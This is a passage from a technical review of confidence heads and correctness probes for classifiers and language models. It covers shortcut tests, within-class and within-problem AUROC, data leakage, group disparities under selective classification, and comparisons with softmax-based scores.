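Writing the confidence first takes about 10 tokens, compared with an average of 840 on maths problems for RLCR, which requires the model to finish its answer first. RLCR ranked the maths answers better, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.73, but was slightly worse on code and factual questions. A confidence written first can also influence the answer, because it becomes part of the text the model reads while answering. A separate head's output can influence the answer only if the designer feeds it back to the model.

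### Accuracy and consistency

*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) investigated what a model learns when it trains to predict its own accuracy. The study used ten open-weight models and multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The training target was the probability that the original model assigned to the correct option, which is the true class probability that ConfidNet also predicts.

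They attached a linear head to the last layer and trained it together with adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters inside the otherwise frozen model. The adapted model could no longer answer questions, so the original model supplied the answers, much as the classifier does when a confidence head has its own copy of the backbone. They tested the method on questions from categories absent from the training data, such as philosophy and ophthalmology.

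Before training, the percentages the models wrote barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04 on average). After training, the head's output had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy.

The researchers then compared the head's output with a second quantity, output consistency, which is high when the model concentrates its probability on one option. For M options and an entropy H of the option probabilities, it is

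1 − H/log M.

If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct. The accuracy is 0.97 if that first option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't. A head that has learned only consistency will therefore give confident wrong answers a high score.

This is largely what happened on the medical questions. For one model, the head's output had a 0.94 correlation with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The head gave high scores to many questions on which the model reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, the head's output for the same model correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

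Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to the distance between training and test questions. The arithmetic test set consisted of multiplications by a one-digit number, and the training set included harder multiplications and easy sums. The output of heads trained on arithmetic matched accuracy on new arithmetic questions but matched consistency on medical and academic ones. Across all datasets, the further a question was from its nearest training questions, the more closely the head's output matched consistency.

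They describe these as two forms of self-knowledge. Following consistency resembles introspection, because the model uses a property of its internal state that exists for any question. Following accuracy resembles an outside observer's knowledge, since anyone could learn from past results that this model is good at easy multiplication. Following consistency appeared early in training and carried over to other datasets, while following accuracy appeared later and mostly applied to questions similar to those in training.

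The last layer's features feed directly into the prediction head, so a confidence head placed there might only pick up the option probabilities. To test this, Yax and colleagues retrained every model with the confidence head in the middle of the network. They doubled the size of the adapters to keep the number of trainable parameters the same.

The average correlation between the head's output and accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. On the medical and academic questions, the output still correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy, by about the same margin as before. On arithmetic, its correlation with accuracy had been 0.27 higher than its correlation with consistency, but this difference fell to 0.02.

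The control shows that the consistency signal doesn't depend on reading the final layer. The reason accuracy tracking largely disappeared is less clear. Moving the head to the middle also halved the number of layers processing its input, so the later layers might hold special information about accuracy or might just provide more computation.

For multiple-choice questions, a confidence head that tracks the model's consistency adds little, because consistency can be calculated from the option probabilities. The head is more useful for free-text answers, because it estimates consistency in one pass instead of requiring many sampled answers. Neither sampling nor the head will catch an error that the model makes every time.

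### Transfer in larger studies

Studies with more models and datasets also find that confidence heads lose much of their advantage on unfamiliar tasks. Srey and colleagues trained heads on one dataset and tested them on others. The heads performed clearly worse on the new datasets, especially on those with a different kind of question.

Heads given raw features were among the best on data similar to their training data, but lost much of their advantage on other data. Performance dropped less for heads given a compressed summary, such as the ten largest token probabilities. Larger heads generally transferred worse than linear ones, perhaps because they learned patterns specific to one dataset.

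Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, compared trained confidence heads with a score that needs no training. The score uses the language model's attention heads, which are unrelated to confidence heads and set how much weight each token gives to earlier tokens. In each attention head, a token's weights add up to 1, and the researchers subtracted the sum of their squares from 1. The result is 0 if all the weight is on one token and 0.9 if it is spread evenly over ten. They averaged this over tokens and attention heads, and treated a wider spread as a sign of a wrong answer.

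Across five models and five datasets, this untrained score had an average AUROC of 0.736. A linear confidence head on the final layer reached 0.868 on the kind of data it was trained on, but only 0.739 on other datasets. The study also reports an average drop of 0.299 on other datasets, which doesn't match these figures, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The untrained score was weaker on Llama 3.1, the only model that didn't write out its reasoning before answering.

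*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) reports better results. Its heads score the individual claims in a longer text, so they can flag one false sentence in an otherwise accurate biography. The researchers trained the heads on automatically labelled claims and released versions for several Llama, Gemma 2 and Mistral models. They report that the heads work well across subjects and languages, and detect false claims better than other trained and untrained methods.

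The disagreement may be smaller than it seems. Srey and colleagues point out that earlier tests of transfer on long texts kept the task format similar. For a harder test, they trained heads on short questions and applied them to claims in longer texts about 500 subjects, including cities, books and films. The heads that used compressed summaries still gave a useful signal and could compete with heads trained on limited labels from the new task, though results varied by setting.

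Transfer to new subjects therefore seems easier than transfer to new kinds of task. A designer who has to change the task can collect new labels with fairly little effort. In Srey and colleagues' experiments, a linear head needed only about 128 to 256 graded answers to reach a useful AUROC, and further labels brought modest gains.

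## Testing the confidence head for shortcuts

A confidence head that does well on one dataset and badly on another may have learned a shortcut, such as relying on a hospital's stamp instead of the scan itself. A high AUROC on ordinary test data doesn't rule this out, because the test data usually contain the same cue. A designer should check for at least five shortcuts.

| Shortcut | How it arises | Test that exposes it |
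|---|---|---|
| Repeating the softmax response | The head reads the same features that produce the class probabilities | Measure what the head adds to the softmax response |
| Scoring each predicted class by its average accuracy | The features reveal the predicted class, and some classes have more errors | Compare answers within each predicted class |
| Recognising memorised examples | The head trains on inputs that the classifier has memorised | Compare scores for right answers on training inputs and new inputs |
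| Reading topic, date, length or difficulty | The classifier fails more often on some kinds of input | Compare the head with baselines that read only the input, and compare attempts at the same problem |
| Relying on the classifier's misleading cue | Both heads learn from the same features and data | Use test inputs on which the cue misleads |

The tests below run roughly from least to most work. The early ones need only existing predictions and labels, while the last usually needs new test data.

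### A head that knows only the predicted class

Suppose a classifier labels 500 photographs "cat" and 500 "lynx", and 10 of the "cat" labels and 150 of the "lynx" labels are wrong. A confidence head that outputs 0.98 for every "cat" and 0.70 for every "lynx" is perfectly calibrated, because 98% of the "cat" labels and 70% of the "lynx" labels are correct.

To find its AUROC, one can pair each of the 840 right answers with each of the 160 wrong ones.

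| Pair | Number of pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Right "cat", wrong "lynx" | 490 × 150 = 73,500 | 1 |
| Both answers in the same predicted class | 490 × 10 + 350 × 150 = 57,400 | ½ |
| Right "lynx", wrong "cat" | 350 × 10 = 3,500 | 0 |

The overall AUROC is (73,500 + 28,700)/134,400, or 0.76. But all the scores within each class are tied, so the AUROC within each class is 0.5, and the scores don't separate doubtful photographs from clear ones.

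The score still lowers selective risk. A system that accepts only the half of the photographs with the highest confidence scores has an error rate of 2%, compared with 16% for all the photographs. But that system never answers "lynx", and a table with two numbers would work as well as the head.

This shortcut is easy to learn because the prediction head only works if the features identify the predicted class. The softmax response doesn't identify the class, so a confidence head can outperform it using the predicted class alone.

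### Baselines that read only the input

A simple classifier can often predict the network's mistakes without using the network's features. It might use a photograph's brightness, resolution and camera model, or a question's length, topic and any year it mentions. If this baseline ranks answers as well as the confidence head does, the head's AUROC is no evidence that the head uses anything from inside the network.

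In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) ran this comparison on probes, which are small classifiers trained on a frozen network's features. A probe that predicts correctness is a confidence head. Kazei points out that when a test set combines easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training data ends, "correct" and "before the cutoff" are nearly the same label. A probe can then succeed by detecting that a question mentions 2025.

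To separate the two labels, Kazei added obscure questions about older facts, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The full set had 143 well-known questions, 153 obscure ones and 488 recent ones. Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, correctly answered 62% of the well-known questions, 33% of the obscure ones and 19% of the recent ones.

The probe read the features at the last token of the question. Kazei compared it with four baselines, which used the question's words, simple counts such as its length, the subject area, and the category (well-known, obscure or recent). The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether the model's answer would be right.

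| Questions | Always predicting the commoner outcome | Strongest baseline | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Before the cutoff | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% |
| Obscure only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% |

On questions from before the cutoff, the probe beat a constant guess by 32 percentage points. It beat the strongest baseline by only 3 points, which is within the variation between test folds. On the obscure questions, it did worse than the baseline.

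Adding obscure questions makes it possible to test the probe on older questions alone, where the cutoff can't help. The date cue remains in the full set, though. Scoring every older question 1 and every recent one 0 would give an AUROC of about 0.68 without the obscure questions and 0.66 with them.

Kazei's results varied across models, so one failure shouldn't count against every probe. On balanced samples from two trivia datasets, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B beat the strongest baseline by 24.9 and 21.3 percentage points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B. When Kazei moved the Llama probe to another dataset without retraining, it kept 81% of its lead over a constant guess. The probes on Qwen and Gemma 2 2B did worse on average than a constant guess when moved this way.

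For models that write out their reasoning, the baseline can also use the written solution. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3 on 35,854 hard maths problems, with 144,000 written solutions from each model. Their text baseline used eleven features of a solution, such as the frequency of checking and backtracking sentences and the position of the final answer.

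To count as using information in the hidden states, a probe had to beat the strongest baseline by 0.05 in AUROC, a threshold set in advance. The probe fell short, reaching 0.81 for both models, while the text baseline reached 0.78 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Adding the probe's score to the text features still raised AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, which suggests that the probe carries a little extra information. The probe may have been at a disadvantage, because for about half of the solutions the features stored for the last step came from an earlier step.

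Problem length is a useful baseline because it is easy to measure. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) compares it with a probe that predicts how robust a reasoning model's answers are. The probe was 12 percentage points more accurate, but with only 34 test cases, the 95% interval ran from 2 to 26 points. The same cases had influenced the probe's design.

When a baseline matches the head, the simplest remedy is to use the baseline. A designer who still wants a head can train it on data in which the baseline's features no longer predict correctness. If the baseline uses answer length, for example, the designer could pair each wrong answer with a right one of about the same length. The head may match the baseline without using the same features, so it is worth checking whether the two make the same mistakes before discarding either.

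### The gain over softmax response and predicted class

The next comparison gives the baseline everything the classifier already reports. Let k be the predicted class, s the softmax response and z the confidence head's raw score. On held-out data, a designer can fit the model

log odds of being right = a_k + b log(s/(1 − s)) + d z,

once without the last term and once with it. The difference in AUROC on a further set of data is the head's contribution.

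In the cat and lynx example, the constants are log(490/10) = 3.89 for "cat" and log(350/150) = 0.85 for "lynx". These constants alone reproduce the head's scores, so adding z changes nothing. With a thousand classes, many will have few or no errors, so their constants should be pulled towards a common value. Otherwise the baseline overfits and the head's gain looks larger than it is.

A real gain is possible because the logits discard most of what the features contain. A typical prediction head computes the logits as Wh + b, so any change in the features h that W maps to zero leaves every class probability the same. With 512 features and ten classes, there are at least 502 independent directions for such changes. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) points out that scores computed only from the logits miss these changes, just as the softmax response does. In its experiments on image classifiers,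 measures of how typical the features were of the predicted class added useful information to the softmax response, but measures of how well the features separate the classes added none.

A simpler version of this test groups predictions with similar softmax responses and measures the head's AUROC within each group. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) applies it to VGGT, a network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs and outputs a confidence. Over all pairs of photographs, this confidence predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.80, and a probe on the network's features reached 0.93. The paper also split the pairs into quarters by VGGT's confidence. Within each quarter, the AUROC of VGGT's confidence was close to chance, but the probe's was not.

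VGGT's confidence does poorly within a quarter partly because the pairs in a quarter all have similar confidence. The probe's success there is informative because a probe that only repeated the confidence would also have fallen to chance.

If the head adds nothing to the softmax response and the class, the system can do without it. The features may still contain more information, though, because a head trained on too few errors could fail in the same way. Before removing the head, a designer could collect more held-out mistakes or connect it to an earlier layer. If the head does improve on the softmax response and the class, this shows only that it uses some further information, which could still be the topic or difficulty of the input.

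### Scores within a class

AUROC over all predictions is a weighted average of two kinds of comparison. In the cat and lynx example, 42.7% of the right-wrong pairs lie within one predicted class, and the head gets half credit for them. The other 57.3% compare answers from different classes, and it ranks 95.5% of those correctly:

0.427 × 0.5 + 0.573 × 0.955 = 0.76.

Reporting within-class AUROC separately prevents good ranking between classes from hiding poor ranking within them. Examples should be grouped by predicted class rather than true class, because the system doesn't know the true class when it decides whether to answer. The same calculation works for any other attribute that might act as a cue, such as the hospital that took a scan or the subject of a question.

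Small classes give noisy results. If a useless head outputs a different random score for every answer, the standard error of its AUROC with m wrong and n right answers is

√((m + n + 1)/(12mn)).

The standard error of the AUROC is 0.028 for the lynxes, which have 150 errors, and 0.092 for the cats, which have 10. An AUROC of 0.65 among the cats could therefore easily be chance. Averaging over many classes reduces the noise.

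VGGT's probe passes a test of this kind. Failure rates ranged from 27% for pictures of buildings and textures to 74% for pictures of the sky, so the probe could have scored well just by recognising the category. But it also beat the network's own confidence within every category except one.

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) trained a probe to predict which sets of physics problems would make a language model's confidence drop. They wrote the problems in sets of four that differed only in one irrelevant detail. On 15 new sets, the probe had an AUROC of 0.82 overall but only 0.67 to 0.69 within each type of irrelevant detail, so part of the overall score came from recognising the type. The size of this effect is uncertain because there were only five sets of one type and ten of the other. AUROC compares sets where confidence dropped with sets where it didn't, and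 these numbers allow at most 6 and 25 such pairs.

When a confidence head does no better than chance at separating right from wrong answers within each class, balancing its training data can help. If right and wrong answers carry equal total weight in each predicted class, the best a head that uses only the class can do is output 0.5 everywhere. The loss then falls only if the head finds differences between answers in the same class. After training, adding 3.89 to the log odds for "cat" and 0.85 for "lynx" restores the real difference between the two classes. But each of the ten wrong "cat" answers counts 49 times as much as a right one, so the head may just memorise them. Collecting more errors in that class is better where possible.

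### Scores within a problem

For language models, an even closer comparison is between right and wrong attempts at the same question. The attempts share the question's topic, date, length and difficulty, so the head can't use these to rank the right ones above the wrong ones.

In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) measured AUROC this way for models that write programs. They counted an attempt as correct if it passed the available tests, and used only problems with both passing and failing attempts. Their probe was the difference between the average features of passing and failing programs. In the main comparisons, they first subtracted each problem's average features from those of its attempts, so differences between problems couldn't influence the probe.

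| Model | Problems | Attempts | Probe | Strongest confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder-7B | 19 | 95 | 0.842 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 56 | 448 | 0.677 | 0.703 |

The confidence scores came from the models' own token probabilities, and the probe showed no consistent advantage over them. The study is too small to show that the probe and the scores are equally good, particularly with only 19 problems for DiffuCoder. The researchers also picked the probe's best layer using the same data on which they reported its results, which favours the probe.

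The probe might have been detecting untidy code rather than mistakes. To check this, the researchers made small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", which can break a program while leaving its style almost unchanged. DiffuCoder's probe still had an AUROC of 0.67 on 392 altered programs from one benchmark and 0.69 on 334 from another. This is good evidence that the probe detects something about correctness, although the model's token probabilities detect it about as well.

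*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. A probe read a language model's features over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on logic questions, before the model stated an answer. The probe had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for token confidence. On 1,164 further questions, adding the probe to token confidence raised AUROC by 0.153. When the baseline also included facts about the question, such as its length and the number of steps needed to solve it, the gain fell to 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). This comparison was strict because the baseline also included which option was correct.

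Difficulty was only part of the explanation. In 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. But a simple classifier that used only the words of the question and those 48 tokens reached 75%.

The timing of the answers suggests that both may have been detecting whether the model had rushed. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually came earlier in the text than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of the pairs correctly when the wrong answer came first, but only 52% of the rest. Rushing is a property of the particular answer, so it can be legitimate evidence, but a head that depends on it will fail on questions that the model answers quickly and correctly.

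If the within-problem AUROC is near 0.5, the head is scoring the question rather than the answer. If the head takes only the question as input, the obvious fix is to give it the finished answer instead. Otherwise, the designer can train it on pairs of attempts at the same problem, or subtract each problem's average features, as Miglani and colleagues did. Scores from a head trained this way may no longer be comparable across problems, so it may also need a separate difficulty score.

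### When difficulty is a useful signal

A difficulty score is useful for decisions about the question itself, such as whether to pass it to a person or how much computation to spend on it. Declining the questions with the highest difficulty scores can also lower selective risk, provided that new questions have a similar mix of difficulty. Because the score depends only on the question, it can't show whether a second attempt has corrected the first.

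Difficulty also differs from one model's chance of being right. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) defined a problem's difficulty as the share of reference models that got it wrong, and compared this with several confidence signals on two sets of competition maths problems. One signal measured how often a model changed its answer when the problem was reworded. Its correlations with difficulty on the two sets were 0.56 and 0.53, compared with 0.26 and 0.24 for the average uncertainty of the model's tokens.

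The correlation for reworded problems still averaged 0.49 among problems that the model had answered correctly. A score can therefore follow difficulty even when every answer is correct. In one case, Qwen3-8B solved a problem that three quarters of the reference models failed, but its answers to seven reworded versions agreed in only 4 of 21 pairs. A score based on this agreement would correctly indicate that the problem was hard, but using it to detect errors would wrongly flag the model's answer.

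### Keeping related examples together

As in cross-fitting, examples from the same source should stay on the same side of every split. If one solution to a maths problem is in the training data and another is held out, the head can learn from the first that the problem is hard and use this to score the second.

Subhnil and colleagues measured the effect by training their probe twice, once with the data split by solution and once with it split by problem. When they split by solution, 97.6% of the validation solutions were for problems that also appeared in the training data.

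| Measure | Split by solution | Split by problem |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, 4-billion-parameter model | 0.817 | 0.814 |
| AUROC, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.817 | 0.809 |
| Difference in missed errors, 4-billion-parameter model | 0.085 | 0.037 |

The leak barely changed AUROC, but it more than doubled the effect in the last row. That row compares wrong solutions that a single step had made impossible to rescue with wrong solutions that could still have ended correctly. It shows how much more often the probe gave the first kind a confidence of at least 0.5, after adjusting for length, difficulty and other variables. The researchers had set 0.08 as the smallest effect that would count, so the leaky split would have reversed their conclusion for this model.

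These results come from tens of thousands of problems with about four solutions each. Leakage could matter more when a few sources supply most of the examples, as with many short clips from one recording. Kirin reports that random splitting inflated results in an earlier paper on the same model, where each source item produced several training rows. Kazei split questions at random even though they came from 21 template files with up to 100 questions each, so near-duplicates could appear on both sides of the split. Any such overlap probably helped the text baselines as well as the probe, but a split grouped by template file would show whether it did.

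If AUROC drops under a grouped split, the head has relied on a cue that related examples share, though the drop doesn't identify which one. The designer should use the grouped split to choose settings and thresholds as well as for the final test, and collect further examples from new sources.

Memorisation of the classifier's training examples needs a separate check. The classifier gets most of those examples right, so a confidence head trained on them may learn to treat familiar-looking features as a sign of a right answer. To test for this, one can compare correctly classified examples, half from the training data and half from new data of the same kind, and calculate how often the head scores a training example higher than a new one. A result near 50% is reassuring, while 90% means that the head's scores largely separate the classifier's training examples from new ones.

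A head that measured only image difficulty would, if anything, give the training examples lower scores, because they include hard images that the classifier gets right only by having memorized them. A high result means that scores on training data are useless for setting a threshold. The head might still rank new examples well, so whether to keep it should depend on its AUROC on them. Training the head on held-out or cross-fitted predictions fixes the problem and also gives it more errors to learn from.

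### When both outputs rely on the same cue

A shortcut is most dangerous when the classifier and the confidence head both use it. Doctors often treat pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, with a chest drain. A classifier can therefore learn to rely on the drain and miss patients who have fluid but no drain. These patients most need a diagnosis, because nobody has treated them yet. If the confidence score also depends on the drain, it will be high when the classifier misses these patients.

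*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studies the effects of letting such a classifier decline to answer. In the invented example below, the system accepts the 700 scans with the highest confidence out of 1,000.

| Patients | Scans | Right answers | Accepted | Right among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid but no drain | 100 | 40 (40%) | 40 | 10 (25%) |
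| All others | 900 | 855 (95%) | 660 | 653 (98.9%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 895 (89.5%) | 700 | 663 (94.7%) |

Overall accuracy rises by about five percentage points, but accuracy for the untreated patients falls from 40% to 25%. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would consider this a success.

Jones and colleagues compare each system with a reference that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chooses them without regard to group. Here the system accepts 663 of the 895 right answers, or 74%, and 37 of the 105 wrong ones, or 35%. At these rates, the reference would accept about 30 right answers and 21 wrong ones for the untreated patients, an accuracy of 58%. The gap between 58% and 25% measures how poorly the confidence score works for this group.

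Classifiers were tested on five datasets where they are known to use misleading cues. The tasks were recognising hair colour, water birds, pleural effusion, toxic comments and logical relations between sentences. The cues included gender, photo backgrounds and words such as "not". Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers answered fewer inputs.

The results were much worse for the group with the lowest initial accuracy. Its accuracy fell on the hair-colour task and had no steady trend on three others. On the sentence task, answering only half the inputs raised its accuracy from 65% to 75%, but raised the next-worst group's accuracy from 77% to 95%. On all five tasks, the lowest-accuracy group did worse than under the reference.

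The explanation depends on the margin, which equals the system's confidence if its answer is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. With a cutoff of τ, the system answers only when its confidence is at least τ, so right answers have margins of at least τ and wrong ones have margins of at most −τ. Suppose that a group's margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A cutoff of 1 raises accuracy from 84% to 96% if the mean margin is 1, but lowers it from 40% to 32% if the mean is −0.25. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, a stricter cutoff raises accuracy for groups that start above 50% and lowers it for groups that start below 50%.

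These experiments used the softmax response and an average over runs with random units switched off, so they don't show that a trained confidence head would fail in the same way. A head might do better, because held-out errors are concentrated in cases where the cue misleads, and correctness labels could teach it to recognise those cases. This requires enough such cases in the training data and features that still contain some sign of the fluid. The designer should therefore plot accuracy against coverage for each group that a known cue might affect.

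### Changing the cue directly

Changing the cue while leaving the right answer unchanged can show which output relies on the cue. The plot doesn't show this, even if accuracy falls in one group. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) uses a generative model to add a suspected cue to an image or remove it, then measures how much the classifier's confidence changes. In a network with two outputs, a case that was originally right with high confidence has four possible results, because the class can stay right or become wrong and the confidence can stay high or fall.

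| Prediction after the change | Confidence stays high | Confidence falls |
|---|---|---|
| Still right | Neither output relied on the cue | Only the confidence relied on it |
| Now wrong | Both outputs fail together | The confidence gives a useful warning |

The edit must not change anything else that matters. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar ensured this for physics problems by using software to prove that each changed detail couldn't affect the answer. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of an object and also mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly for all four floor areas, but the probability it assigned to the right answer fell by a factor of 2.8 between the smallest and the largest. An irrelevant change lowered that probability by a factor of at least 1.65 in half of the 140 sets of problems, compared with 23% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

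If only the confidence head relies on the cue, new training examples can often correct it. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the colour of a particular shape in a diagram. In pilot tests, some probes were almost perfect because they predicted whatever colour appeared in their part of the image, without identifying the right shape. The researchers solved this by adding an equal number of diagrams without the shape, labelled "absent". For a confidence head, the equivalent is to add cases where the cue is present but the classifier is wrong, and cases where the cue is absent but the classifier is right.

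If both outputs fail together, the classifier is the first thing to fix. Jones and colleagues trained classifiers with group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. The resulting classifiers had similar accuracy in every group, and declining doubtful inputs then raised accuracy at roughly the same rate in all of them. In their account for the Stanford AI Lab, the researchers acknowledge that the method requires someone to identify the groups in advance and label every training example with its group.

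The validation data used to decide when to stop training also matter. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares validation sets in which a misleading cue is equally common in both classes with sets in which the cue still correlates with the diagnosis. Networks became much more overconfident in their middle layers with the correlated sets, probably because those sets did not penalise use of the cue. A balanced validation set needs far fewer group labels than group DRO, so it is a sensible first step when a designer already suspects a particular cue.

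## Comparing the head with simpler scores and setting a threshold

A confidence head that passes the shortcut tests still has to prevent more errors than a simpler score that needs no extra training. Joint training complicates this comparison because it changes the classifier, and AUROC can improve when a classifier makes extra errors that are easy to detect. AURC is less prone to this problem because it counts the extra errors.

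In Jaeger and colleagues' FD-Shifts benchmark, the two measures gave conflicting results for ConfidNet, the head that predicts a frozen classifier's true class probability. The first and last rows below come from their main comparison on CIFAR-100. The middle row comes from their test of rounding errors, which used a classifier as accurate as ConfidNet's. AURC values here and in later tables are in units of 0.001, and lower is better.

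| Classifier | Score | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without dropout | Softmax response | 75.1% | 87.4% | 70.2 |
| With dropout | Softmax response | 73.3% | 87.3% | 77.4 |
| With dropout | ConfidNet | 73.3% | 88.9% | 72.7 |

For each score, Jaeger and colleagues used validation data to decide whether to train the classifier with dropout, and chose it for ConfidNet but not for the softmax response. ConfidNet lowered the dropout classifier's AURC by 4.7, but dropout had raised it by 7.2, so the complete system was worse than a classifier with neither dropout nor the head. Because ConfidNet ranked errors better, choosing by AUROC would have selected the worse system.

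### Separating training from scoring

A fair comparison applies every score to the classifier from each training method. The table shows this comparison for the earlier experiment in which researchers discarded SelectiveNet's selection head, with error rates on ImageNet100 at 80% coverage.

| Classifier | Softmax response | Learned head |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.99% | not tested |
| Joint training | 4.47% | 6.00% |

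Joint training lowers the result by 0.52 percentage points (softmax column), and changing the score raises it by 1.53 points (bottom row). Someone who compared only the two complete systems would see a rise of 1.01 points and might wrongly blame joint training.

A designer would make the missing comparison by freezing a trained ordinary classifier and then training a confidence head on it. Joint training is worth its risks only if it performs better than this simpler arrangement.

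The rows of the comparison table should differ only in what the designer wants to test. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, point out that many studies compare a method that needs dropout with the softmax response of a network trained without it. To avoid this, they trained all their main models with dropout. That makes the scores comparable, but if dropout harms the classifier, as it did on CIFAR-100, every score in the study comes from a weakened classifier. A designer with enough computing power can treat dropout as another training method and give it its own row.

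Researchers also disagree about which measure to use. Bernhardt and colleagues avoid risk-coverage curves because a more accurate classifier has a lower curve even if its confidence score is no better. Jaeger and colleagues avoid relying on AUROC because it does not show any damage to the classifier. Both are right when a table has a row for each classifier and a column for each confidence score. AUROC suits comparisons within a row, while comparisons between rows need AURC or the selective risk at the coverage the system will use.

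Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, trained SelectiveNet, froze both of its heads, and compared scores from the same trained network. The selection head ranked errors better than the softmax response on CIFAR-10 but worse on the full ImageNet dataset, which has a thousand classes. Both results held when they added corrupted images to the test set. They left out Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training because those methods add an abstain class to the softmax. The softmax response then depends on whether the researcher removes that class first, so a study that includes these methods should state which version it used.

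### A stronger simple score

The plain softmax response can be a weak baseline. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to fix a broken confidence estimator*, tested 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers and found that for some very accurate ones, this score did a poor job of ranking errors below correct predictions. They fixed the ranking using only the logits.

One repair divides every logit by the p-norm of all the logits, (Σ|z_k|^p)^(1/p), and uses the largest result as the confidence. This score does not depend on the overall size of the logits. With p = 2, the logits (4, 2, 1) and (8, 4, 2) both score 0.87, although their softmax responses are 0.84 and 0.98. Cattelan and Silva chose p on held-out images to minimise AURC. The table gives normalised AURC, where 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 is no better than chance.

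| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.441 | 0.184 |
| Softmax response, usual temperature scaling | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Softmax response, temperature chosen by AURC | 0.202 | 0.184 |
| Gap between the two largest logits | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Largest normalised logit | 0.170 | 0.202 |

Temperature scaling barely affected the ranking in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, but on EfficientNet-V2-XL the right temperature more than halved the normalised AURC. The usual method sets the temperature to improve the probabilities rather than the ranking, so it achieved much less. Cattelan and Silva report that normalisation achieved gains of this size with at most one labelled image per class.

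A confidence head that beats the network's raw softmax response may only be correcting for the size of the logits. The designer should therefore tune the simple score on the same held-out data that the head gets. Tuning doesn't always help, as with VGG16, so Cattelan and Silva use the softmax response whenever a new score fails to beat it on held-out data. The same rule works for a confidence head.

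Two scores can also differ much more at low coverage than their averages over all coverage levels suggest. Liang and colleagues tested EVA, an ImageNet classifier with 88.8% accuracy. Averaged over all coverage levels, the selective risk was 3.4% for the softmax response and 2.4% for the gap between the two largest logits. Averaged over coverage levels up to 10%, the risks were 3.2% and 0.16%. The second comparison would matter far more to a hospital that wants to automate only its clearest cases.

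### Errors on familiar inputs

The six image datasets in FD-Shifts are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers), iWildCam (animals photographed by automatic cameras), BREEDS (ImageNet photographs grouped into 13 broad classes) and CAMELYON (microscope images of lymph-node tissue). Jaeger and colleagues tested the three learned scores only on convolutional networks. The table gives AURC on test images of the same kind as the training images. An averaged softmax response is the mean over 50 runs, each with random units switched off.

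| Dataset | Softmax response | Averaged softmax response | ConfidNet | Hints | Deep Gamblers, abstain class | Deep Gamblers, averaged softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 95.8 | 101 | 54.8 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 | 9.71 | 11.0 | 7.05 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 33.8 | 4.08 | 4.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 89.8 | 66.3 |
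| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.22 | 5.39 | 5.29 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.81 | 7.27 | 5.68 | 4.63 |

The learned scores did best on CAMELYON. ConfidNet's AURC was half that of the plain softmax response, and both classifiers had an accuracy of 94.0%, so the gain came from better ranking. Deep Gamblers did even better, but its classifier was also more accurate, at 96.3%. Its averaged softmax response did nearly as well as its abstain class, so most of its gain probably came from training.

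All three learned scores also slightly beat the plain softmax response on CIFAR-10, but none clearly beat the averaged version. On iWildCam, ConfidNet's AURC was more than twice that of the softmax response.

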